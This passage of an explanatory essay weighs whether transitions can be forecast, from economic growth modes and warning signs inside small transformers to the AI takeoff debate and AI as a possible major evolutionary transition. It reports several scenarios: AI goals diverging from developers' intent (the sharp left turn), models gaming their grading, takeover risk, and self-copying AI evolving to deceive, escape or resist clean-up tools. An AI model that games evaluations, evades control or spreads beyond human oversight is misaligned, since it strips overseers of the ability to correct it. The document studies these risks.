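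Whether a transition can be predicted depends on which account applies. A hard step comes without warning, because its chance in the coming year is the same however long the wait has been. The soups of random programs behaved this way before a replicator appeared. But if transitions depended on rising oxygen, an observer who knew the thresholds could have tracked the oxygen level and estimated when each transition would become possible. Hanson doubts that any hard step lies between us and spreading through space, because if we do that at all, it will probably take far less than a million years.

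### Growth modes of the economy

Hanson has also used past transitions to make a forecast. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a curve to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the last two million years. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy has grown in three modes, each with its own steady doubling time. Hanson uses the earlier growth of animal brains as a fourth point of comparison.

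| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times |

The model's doubling time for the industrial economy is shorter than the actual figure of roughly 15 years because the model treats the change from farming to industry as still incomplete. If the next mode brings a similar speed-up, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

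Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by assuming that the industrial mode would produce roughly as much growth as earlier modes had. Comparing it with hunting and farming gave 1976 and 1996, which had both passed by the time Hanson revised the paper in 2000, and comparing it with brain growth gave 2072. A slightly different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson tested the method by refitting the curves to data up to 1900. The new fit gave nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but dated the arrival of the industrial mode to about 2060 instead of 2020. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the method predicts dates less reliably than growth rates.

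Even the predicted speed depends on the type of curve. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which described the data almost as well and did better on the test from 1900. With that curve, the next doubling time could be from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of another version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

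The data are also poor. According to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a widely used set of population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's output estimates for that period rest on the same kind of population figures. A commenter added that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable numbers than one in which growth speeds up smoothly.

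In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, David Roodman, who has built a rival model of long-run growth, said that Hanson's method, taken one step further, implies that the growth mode after next could arrive within days and double the economy every few seconds. No real economy could do that, so the pattern must break at some point, and we can't tell from three past speed-ups whether it will break before the next one. Roodman still thinks the history is a reason to take extreme growth seriously.

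### Slower recovery before a collapse

Someone with access to the system itself can look for signs that it is about to change. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, which appears in magnets near their critical temperature and in many other systems close to a threshold. A simple equation shows why:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *x*<sup>2</sup>.

Here *x* might be the size of a population and *a* how favourable its conditions are. When *a* is positive, *x* settles at √*a*, and a small disturbance dies away at a rate of 2√*a*. With time in days, 14% of a disturbance is left after one day when *a* = 1, but 82% is left when *a* = 0.01. When *a* falls below zero, the resting point disappears and *x* collapses.

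An observer can see two effects without knowing the equation. Each day's value predicts the next day's more accurately, because disturbances last longer. Fluctuations also grow, because each new disturbance adds to what is left of the earlier ones. With random daily disturbances of the same size, the variance is about three times as large at *a* = 0.01 as at *a* = 1.

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues tested this on laboratory yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012). Yeast cells cooperate to break down the sucrose they live on, so a dense population can thrive where a sparse one starves. The experimenters repeatedly diluted the populations, and heavier dilution made it harder for the yeast to recover. As the populations neared the tipping point, they became more vulnerable to disturbance, and fluctuations in their density grew larger and lasted longer.

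The experiment is convincing partly because the researchers could locate the tipping point. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes a later experiment in which yeast populations were stable when diluted 1,400-fold and died out at 1,600-fold. The researchers used a fitted model to estimate the threshold at about 1,505-fold. Nobody has this information in nature. Jeff Gore, who led the 2012 study, told MIT News that it is very hard to prove in the wild that a sudden change happened in this way.

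Even in the laboratory, measurements become harder close to the threshold. Fluctuations get larger and recovery gets slower, so an observer needs to watch for longer when there is less time left. The warning signs also fail in some systems. *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries* cites studies in which the indicators did not rise before a sudden shift, and notes that variance can fall instead. *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* reports that other studies found populations declining without first recovering more slowly from disturbances.

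Some transitions should give no such warning even in theory. Slower recovery from small disturbances shows that a state is becoming unstable, but chance can push a system out of a state that is still quite stable. This happens when supercooled water freezes and when life begins in Wu and Higgs's model. Away from the growing patch of replicators, the lifeless mixture in that model recovers as quickly as before, so measurements there would look normal until the patch arrived.

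### A warning sign inside small transformers

In a neural network, the formation of a part that an ability depends on could be a warning sign that the ability is coming. An induction head, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence, needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the formation of the previous-token head to forecast when a model would learn to copy.

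Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which sequences often repeat. The models differed only in their random seeds but learned to copy anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 steps into training. Howe set an alarm to go off when a model's previous-token head reached a set strength, and copying followed a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of the training time. The models learned to copy in almost exactly the order in which their alarms went off.

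The training loss ranked the models in nearly the same order, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. A method can therefore rank models correctly and still be useless as a warning, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the lead time too.

To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn to copy, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe then set the rule in advance and tested it on new models. The forecast was a 300-step window, which contained the true time of the transition for all 10 wider models and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different language.

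Howe then designed a language to trigger false alarms. In it, the previous token helps to predict the next even when nothing repeats, so training favors a previous-token head whether or not the model can learn to copy. Howe trained 10 models that were blocked from learning to copy, and the alarm went off on all 10. The earlier tests had not shown that the head, though necessary for copying, is not sufficient.

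Howe repaired the rule by requiring two signs at once, the head and an early, slight improvement at copying. This gave no false alarms on the 10 blocked models, and the median warning on the others rose to 1,900 steps. However, changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) or the number of examples per step stretched the delay between alarm and event by up to 2.35 times, so the delay could no longer be treated as fixed. Across 80 runs, the alarm still came about 84% of the way through the time the model needed to learn to copy. Under Howe's final rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would put the event between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule held on all five new models, but nobody knows why the share should be 84%.

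Howe also studied 466 runs of grokking, in which a network masters a task long after memorising its training data. One general-purpose measure, which required no knowledge of the task, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it gave false alarms on new runs, and turned out to have mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training. Critical slowing down is also a general-purpose sign, so this is a reason to be cautious about using it on neural networks.

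The study has one author, and its forecasts cover a single ability that researchers already understood well. The models in the main experiments had two layers and learned artificial languages. Howe did find the previous-token head forming before the copying ability in three families of public language models, but developers released only a few saved versions of each, and usually one run per set-up. That is enough to show the order of events but not to test a forecast for an individual run.

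### From small models to larger ones

Howe's forecasts apply within one training run. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs to predict its abilities before the run starts, and Howe cites two studies of this problem.

Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting emergent abilities with infinite resolution evaluation*, let a model try each problem many times and counted how many attempts it needed to succeed once. They could therefore measure success rates far below 1%, even for small models that would score zero on an ordinary test. They used a series of small models to forecast the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on a programming test before training it, and the forecast was very close to the actual score.

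Suppose a model solves a type of problem 0.01% of the time, and one with ten times the compute solves it 0.1% of the time. The odds of success have grown tenfold. If they keep growing at that rate, the next three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, will succeed 1%, 9% and 50% of the time. A test of 100 such problems would show almost no success until the fourth model.

However, the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the growth rate. If the odds of success grow 8-fold per step after the second model, the fifth succeeds 34% of the time, and if they grow 12-fold, it succeeds 63% of the time. The method also assumes that the growth rate stays constant, and it doesn't work for abilities at which small models never succeed.

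Snell, Klein and Zhong (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task. This made the ability to do it appear at a smaller scale, which gave them more points for fitting a curve. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Developers often increase compute by more than that between generations.

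Chance limits both methods. When success depends on the random seed, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the best possible forecast for a single large model is a probability, and a developer who trains only one model can't check whether that probability was right.

### What a forecaster of frontier AI could use

The hard-steps model is almost useless for forecasting AI. It describes steps that take billions of years of blind search, and even if it is correct, it gives only average timings for planets where all the steps happened. Hanson's growth modes are slightly more useful, since they give a reason not to dismiss very fast growth just because nobody alive has seen it. But they can't be used to predict a date, and the estimates of speed based on them range from weeks to years.

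Warning signs inside a network could be much more specific. If an ability were going to appear on day 60 of a training run and Howe's 84% held, the warning would come at about day 51, leaving nine days to pause or prepare tests. To trust the warning, a developer would first have to identify the parts that the ability depends on, then train small models that have those parts but can't gain the ability, and check that they don't trigger it.

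False alarms would still be a problem for a developer who monitored many abilities at once. Howe's repaired rule gave no false alarms on 33 blocked models, but a rule that gives false alarms almost 9% of the time would also give none on 33 models one time in twenty. If a developer monitored 100 abilities and five of them were going to appear, a 9% false alarm rate would produce eight or nine false alarms along with the five correct ones.

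Developers can use smaller models to forecast an ability before they spend money on a large run, and they don't need to understand the network to do it. But forecasting requires a test for the ability, and monitoring the network's internals for warning signs requires a known precursor, so neither method covers an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

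## Does human evolution show that intelligence can jump?

Human evolution shows that a fairly small change in a brain can eventually have enormous consequences. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will suddenly gain ability, because at least one cause of the human gain is largely absent from AI training.

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor six or seven million years ago. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains. The two genomes differ at about 35 million of their 3 billion letters, and most of those differences have little or no effect. Yet chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools, while humans have built nuclear power stations. Many people who worry about AI infer that it too could gain a great deal of power from a modest change.

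### Yudkowsky's case for steady returns

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its most detailed form in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks whether improvements in intelligence lead to further improvements. He borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. For AI, we can read *k* as the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + ... improvements, counting the first. The same sum gives the average size of a cluster in a sparse random network. The total has no limit once *k* reaches 1.

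The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of fission takes. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

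Yudkowsky treats human evolution as evidence that *k* could be high for AI. By his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with an ape-sized brain, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the second period should have been far longer than the first.

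Yudkowsky also uses the mathematics of selection. A mutation with a fitness advantage *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years for humans. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the time is about 220,000 years. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, evolution would have slowed almost to a halt. He allows one possible exception, since competition for mates may have disproportionately rewarded slightly cleverer individuals.

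His third piece of evidence is that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. As brains became more efficient, they could have shrunk and done the same thinking with less energy. They grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

These are reasons to think that intelligence did not become sharply harder to improve on the way from ape to human, but they are not evidence of a jump. Yudkowsky's argument for a jump also depends on the claim that an AI system that improved itself would work faster the better it became, whereas natural selection worked on brains from outside. We can't use the fossil record to test that claim, because humans can't redesign their own brains. The evidence for steady returns is also rough. Yudkowsky judges the trend by eye from skulls, tools and campfires, and he notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours,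 so brain size may not have simply kept rising.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same history to make a prediction about safety. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects some AI system to start working well far outside the situations it was trained on, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and he calls this the "sharp left turn". Natural selection did not select humans for rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon. The animal kingdom's performance on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo carried rises sharply when humans arrive.

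Soares thinks the AI's alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intend, would fail at the same moment. Selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these led to offspring. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms. In his view, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so ability tends to spread to new fields, but nothing comparable moves an AI's goals towards ours.

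He adds that he is not talking about AI that improves itself, since humans outstripped other animals without improving themselves in that way. His claim therefore depends even more on the human case than Yudkowsky's does. He lists the usual objections, that natural selection was a poor optimiser and that culture explains the human advantage, but does not answer them.

Soares concedes that, inconveniently, most of the evidence he expects before the turn is already available. He says he might change his mind if AI passed important thresholds without a turn. Since 2022, AI systems have gone from school arithmetic to proofs of famous conjectures over many models, with no single leap across all fields. This counts only somewhat against his view, because developers trained those models heavily on mathematics and he is concerned with abilities that nobody trained for.

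### Selecting for fitness and selecting for usefulness

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the best-known reply in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as heir to Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that takeoff would be gradual.

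Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with the world economy's normal rate of about 3%.

He thinks chimpanzees are of little use for building technology because evolution didn't select them for it. The traits that evolution selects for change smoothly, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage, so usefulness should rise smoothly. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gives an analogy in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity will learn it remarkably fast. This looks like a jump on a graph of the student's algebra ability alone, but their physics ability has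 grown steadily.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. Yudkowsky's main answer was that a smooth series of designs need not have smooth effects. Chimpanzees, for example, have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Similarly, an hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, it was very nearly so and produced hardly any power. He also argued that humans could not have gained so many abilities from so few genetic changes unless some small changes make a mind far more general. Such a change arose in evolution without anyone looking for it, so AI developers might find one too.

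This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show whether developers will reach widely useful systems first. Yudkowsky granted that language model training follows a path a little closer to Christiano's, because it produces systems that cover many subjects shallowly. Such systems have since come into very wide use before any AI has surpassed experts at everything, which fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's.

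Economic growth can't yet settle the question. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, far below 19%. But Yudkowsky expects growth to look ordinary until a sudden end, so this figure isn't evidence against his view.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo questions both halves of Christiano's reply. He gave a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. A commenter pointed out that the reply needs both claims to be true, which has about a 15% chance if they are independent. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he thought an argument with so many layers should not change anyone's overall view by much.

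Ngo's doubt about developers is the stronger one. Developers may overlook an easy improvement for years and then get the whole gain at once. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a mild example, because the jump was real but small compared with the gap between apes and humans.

### Bigger brains or better copying?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the cells in brains by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what one would predict for a primate with a brain of that size. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains grow, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many. The human brain, though its neuron count is remarkable among animals, therefore looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Developers have also made most of their progress with language models by scaling up existing designs. But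 a neuron count gives little information about how the neurons connect.

Humans differ from other animals much more in achievement than in number of neurons, so something else must explain the difference. Stout and Hecht (2017) note that many animals pass on behavioural traditions but none has a culture approaching ours in extent, diversity or complexity. According to one group of explanations, individual humans evolved greater intelligence and therefore built richer cultures. According to the rival group, humans became better at learning from one another, and most of what looks like individual intelligence is knowledge passed down from others.

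The spread of humans around the world suggests that culture played a large role in how they adapted. People left Africa about 60,000 years ago, and by about 10,000 years ago, according to *The cultural evolution of technology*, foragers lived in every land habitat except Antarctica and some remote islands. They survived in the Arctic with clothing, shelter and fire. Genetic evolution would normally take far longer to adapt one species to both tundra and desert.

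Ngo suggests a reason why culture might take off abruptly. Suppose that each person who knows a skill teaches it to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability *p*. The skill then lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) people on average, which is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. If each person teaches two learners, there is a threshold at *p* = 50%. The skill always dies out below it and can last indefinitely above it, because each holder has 2*p* successors on average. A giant cluster forms in a random network at the same threshold. A slow improvement in copying could therefore have made culture grow suddenly.

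A commenter objected that fishing is easier to copy than house-building, so each skill would cross its threshold at a different copying accuracy and the total number of skills could still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point, but thought accuracy mattered more when some skills build on others.

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* offers a way to combine the two explanations, because it treats the great changes in animal minds as changes in how information flows through the nervous system:

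| Architecture | Example | How information flows | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Locally, with no brain | Simple learning, such as getting used to a stimulus |
| Centralised | Flatworms | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining several senses, coordinating limbs |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops that feed results back in | Working memory, linking events separated in time |
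| Laminated | Birds and mammals | In several looping systems that run side by side | Planning over different timescales, improving with practice |
| Reflective | Humans | In ways that the brain itself can represent and change | Flexible "mental programs", efficient use of symbolic language |

Barron, Halina and Klein, who propose this list, think that each change probably began as a way to save energy. A looping network can reuse the same neurons several times, where a one-way network would need more of them. As with chromosomes, the new abilities would have come later. Reflection would have let people put their methods into words as instructions, so that a group could carry out tasks too complex for any one member. On this account, a change in individual brains made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the gain. They acknowledge that the reconstruction is speculative,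 because brains do not fossilise.

### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the cultural explanation makes the human case irrelevant to AI. By his count, if a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation, while natural selection makes one. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

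The human jump came from a vast amount of learning that had previously gone to waste. Pope sees no such reserve in AI, because developers already put most of their computation into training one large model on the accumulated writing of humanity. The closest experimental equivalent he describes ran one learning process inside another, and the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

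The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if humans had taken millions of years of steady gains to reach civilisation, we would surely count that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI. He concluded that the jump that did happen must be some evidence against steady progress. Pope replied that an observation is evidence only if it is more likely under one theory than another, and that he would expect the human jump whether or not intelligence has a general tendency to jump.

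Suppose you start out 20% confident in a general tendency toward jumps, and such a tendency would have made the human jump certain. By Bayes' theorem, your confidence should rise to 83% if the jump had only a 5% chance of happening without the tendency, but only to 22% if culture alone made the jump 90% likely.

Pope is right about the logic but probably too sure of his mechanism. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, yet none has made a comparable jump in capability. Human brains had to change first, whether in copying accuracy, language or reflection, and Pope says little about how abrupt that change was. The human case therefore deserves some weight, though far less than Soares gives it.

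### Which threshold could AI still cross?

In 2013 Yudkowsky considered the objection that humans crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once, when they began to accumulate knowledge. He answered that we may be barely over it. Humans share ideas slowly through speech and writing, and each new scientist needs decades of education, whereas an AI system can copy itself whole. He also gave the best counter-argument, that going from no accumulation to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. But he questioned this, because the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than writing had.

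A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* proposed a related threshold for AI. Language models have read much of what people have written, but they may lack the understanding to combine it well. Past a certain level of understanding, they could suddenly get more out of that text, as a student does after learning how to study.

In the same discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes pointed to learning without a teacher. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go within days by playing against itself, and mathematicians locked in a building for a month would come out knowing more mathematics. The language models of 2023 could not improve in this open-ended way. Byrnes expected that somebody would eventually find a way for them to do so, and that takeoff might follow quickly. Another commenter saw no reason why progress here should be more abrupt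 than in other parts of AI.

Pope answered that such learning works only where a system can judge its own outputs better than it can produce them. This is true of proofs and games, but not of most scientific theories and military strategies. His prediction has held up well, since progress after the first reasoning models sped up most clearly in mathematics and programming.

Byrnes returned to the dispute in 2025 with *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, and traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how far AI systems will act and learn without supervision. His conclusion was mostly pessimistic.

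The threshold both sides take seriously is AI doing AI research. Pope himself allows that this could cause a fast takeoff, with a sharp bend in progress when AI contributes more than people do. He expects it to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, because experimenters can test the effects on existing systems.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

AI systems have begun to do this work. In "TasteVal" (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed experiments and drew conclusions, and a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts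 in December and matched them around the middle of 2026. On this measure, AI improved quickly but smoothly past the human level, though the record covers less than a year.

The time experiments take to run limits how much choosing them well can speed up research. A commenter on Pope's essay gave an example in which a person takes a week to design a three-week training run with a 50% chance of success, while an AI system takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. The AI designs runs more than a hundred times as fast, but achieves only about twice as many successes per day. The reactor's growth was similarly limited by its slowest neutrons. "AI in Science" (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) found a similar bottleneck among 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. About 41% said AI had increased their backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25% said the backlog had shrunk.

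Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Christiano told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he now sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeoff can be continuous and still finish within a few years, and the danger he describes doesn't require a leap like the one from ape to human, so his warning doesn't mean he has accepted Yudkowsky's argument. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still used human evolution as a warning that trained minds end up with goals nobody chose.

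Others expect slower progress. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of past predictions. The panel answered in April and May, before AI systems matched the best experts on TasteVal and before the autumn's results in mathematics.

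## Could AI itself be the next major transition?

AI would be a major transition if AI systems began to reproduce and evolve without human control, or if people and AI came to reproduce only as a unit. Neither has happened, but some evolutionary biologists think either could, perhaps soon.

Their claim is separate from the claim that AI abilities jump. A capability jump changes what a system can do, whereas a major transition changes what reproduces or what offspring inherit. An AI system could settle every open problem in mathematics while its developers still decided when to copy, change or delete it. A program no more capable than today's could start a transition by copying itself between computers with small inherited differences. An organism doesn't need to be clever to exploit another. The rabies virus has only five genes, but it alters the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

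### AI that evolves

Szathmáry, who helped to draw up the original list of major transitions, has warned about this possibility with a virologist and an AI researcher. Their paper, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), uses that name for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Much of an AI system is easy to copy and alter, including the model's parameters, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each task), stored memories, and adapters (small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model for a particular job). If some altered copies spread more than others because of their alterations, all three conditions for natural selection hold.

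Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people define what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Developers already do this when they generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone choosing. Selection arose this way among the self-copying programs in Tierra, though in a sealed environment.

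They don't think breeding is safe either. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait makes the organism harder to control. But developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the team also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

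Resistance to a clean-up tool can spread quickly among self-copying programs. Suppose that a tool deletes 99% of a program's ordinary copies but none of a resistant variant, which starts as one copy in 10,000. If all the survivors multiply at the same rate between clean-ups, the tool will remove 99% of the copies the first time, 98% the second time, about half the third time and only 1% the fourth time.

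AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because a system can pass on what it has learned and can change its own design deliberately instead of relying on random mutation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares these mechanisms mathematically. When learning is effective enough, a population that inherits learned improvements adapts faster than one that relies on mutation and selection, and a population whose members also design and choose new variants adapts faster still.

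Evolvable AI could qualify as a major transition under the information criterion, because it would pass hereditary information from copy to copy as parameters and prompts, without any human brain or gene in between. Szathmáry warns of a transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans", but neither replacement nor dominance is part of the definition. When mammals spread after the large dinosaurs died out, for example, no new kind of individual or form of inheritance appeared.

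AI systems that reproduced and passed files to their offspring would not meet the individuality criterion, at least at first, because no formerly independent units would have given up reproducing alone. At present, the parts of an AI system are easier to separate than the genes of any organism. A user can take a prompt from one system and a compatible adapter from another and run them with the parameters of a third. These parts are more like loose genes in a protocell than genes on a chromosome. A transition in individuality would require them to start spreading only as a set.

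### People and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg describe a possible major transition in which growing dependence turns people and AI into a single unit on which natural selection acts.

People made AI, whereas the mitochondrion began as a bacterium from a separate lineage. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore proposes a new category of transition, in which a lineage produces something that later becomes part of what its offspring inherit. Most products of a lineage do not lead to such a transition. Duplicated genes stay inside the organism, while tools and language influence human evolution without becoming parts of a new individual.

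Rainey's clearest biological precedent for a lineage arising from within is cancer that spreads between animals. One dog's tumour cells gave rise to a population that still passes from dog to dog, and similar cancers exist in Tasmanian devils and in clams and their relatives. These cells reproduce, vary and evolve, but they live as parasites. In a more cooperative case, seen in laboratory microbes, mutant cells that exploit a simple group of cells can, under the right conditions, become the cells from which new groups grow.

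Rainey considers three ways in which AI might join the human lineage, and adds a variant involving businesses:

| Arrangement | What reproduces? | What do offspring inherit? | Do the parts stop reproducing separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI systems that developers keep updating | Only people | Genes and culture, as now | No |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and form partnerships with people | People and AI | Each partner's own traits, and perhaps the pairing | Only if neither could do without the other |
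| AI that parents hand on to their children | Families together with their AI | Genes, plus the contents of the parents' AI | Only if people could no longer have children without it |
| Businesses that encode their routines in AI | Businesses, when someone copies the AI into a new one | Routines, stored knowledge and ways of making decisions | Not the staff, who have children as before |

Today's large language models fit the top row, and Rainey agrees that they do not form a new individual with their users. His strongest candidate for a transition is AI that children inherit from their parents. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he called such transitions "imminently realizable" because they require only that AI affects how many children people have and that parents customarily copy the contents of their devices to their child's.

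The custom might be easy to start, but its evolutionary effects would be very slow, whereas a software company can change every copy of its product in a day. If families with one type of inherited AI had 5% more children than others, that type would take about 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to spread from a tenth of families to nine-tenths.

That difference in speed also undermines the mechanism. Unlike the early mitochondrion, which could spread only by helping its host, an AI assistant sold to millions of people spreads by attracting customers, and could do so even if it reduced the number of children they had. Rainey's proposal therefore needs rules that keep AI within families, despite the strong commercial incentive to distribute it widely.

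Businesses could evolve much faster, since a successful one might be copied within months. Rainey suggests that market competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced similar descendants, and staff who complied with the AI's routines. But the staff would not be parts of the new individual in the way cells are parts of a body, because they can leave and their children do not belong to the company. If businesses could copy the routines only as a complete package, the routines would be the units that lost their independence.

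Rainey warns that people could become something like mitochondria in a union with AI, essential but subordinate. Nothing in evolutionary theory ensures that the partner that started a union will end up in charge. In the origin of eukaryotes, the archaeon that gave rise to the host contributed to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Rainey's warning is about what could follow a transition and is not evidence that one is likely.

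People could also become closely entangled with AI without any of this. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) separates the question of whether a person and an AI system form a unit of selection from the question of whether they think as one. Many biological collectives are units of selection but do not think, and a person could share memory and judgement with an AI system without passing the arrangement on to anyone. Shi describes five levels of integration, from occasional use to a shared store of memories that both partners can revise, and does not consider the deepest level established. Heavy reliance on AI is therefore poor evidence for a new evolutionary individual.

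### AI as another merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose team at Google grew self-copying programs from random code, has a much broader idea of a transition. He draws on the biologist Lynn Margulis's work on symbiogenesis, the merging of different organisms into a more complex one. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he says Darwin's mutation and selection are only half of the story and symbiogenesis is the creative engine of evolution. He also argues that life has always been computational, so two cooperating organisms that merge form a parallel computer.

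In the published conversation *What Is Intelligence?*, the theorist Benjamin Bratton asks Agüera y Arcas whether a lasting symbiosis of human and machine intelligence would be something like a ninth stage after the eight transitions that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed in 1995. Agüera y Arcas says yes. He thinks that mergers happen constantly and that the 1995 list includes only the biggest. For example, termites can eat wood because of microbes in their guts, and a spear is a merger of a stone point and a stick. Each merger supplies new parts for later ones, which would explain why large changes seem to become more frequent over time.

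When Bratton asks for a criterion, Agüera y Arcas suggests judging a change by how much it matters on a planetary scale. AI may well meet that standard, but so does the Industrial Revolution, which he mentions himself. The standard also leaves out reproduction. A spear has no offspring, and a stone point can still be made without a stick. Herron's objection to counting transitions by their importance applies here too.

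Agüera y Arcas also sees symbiogenesis inside AI models, many of which combine specialised sub-networks called experts. These experts are copied only as parts of a whole, but developers usually train them together from the start, so they were never independent reproducers that joined up.

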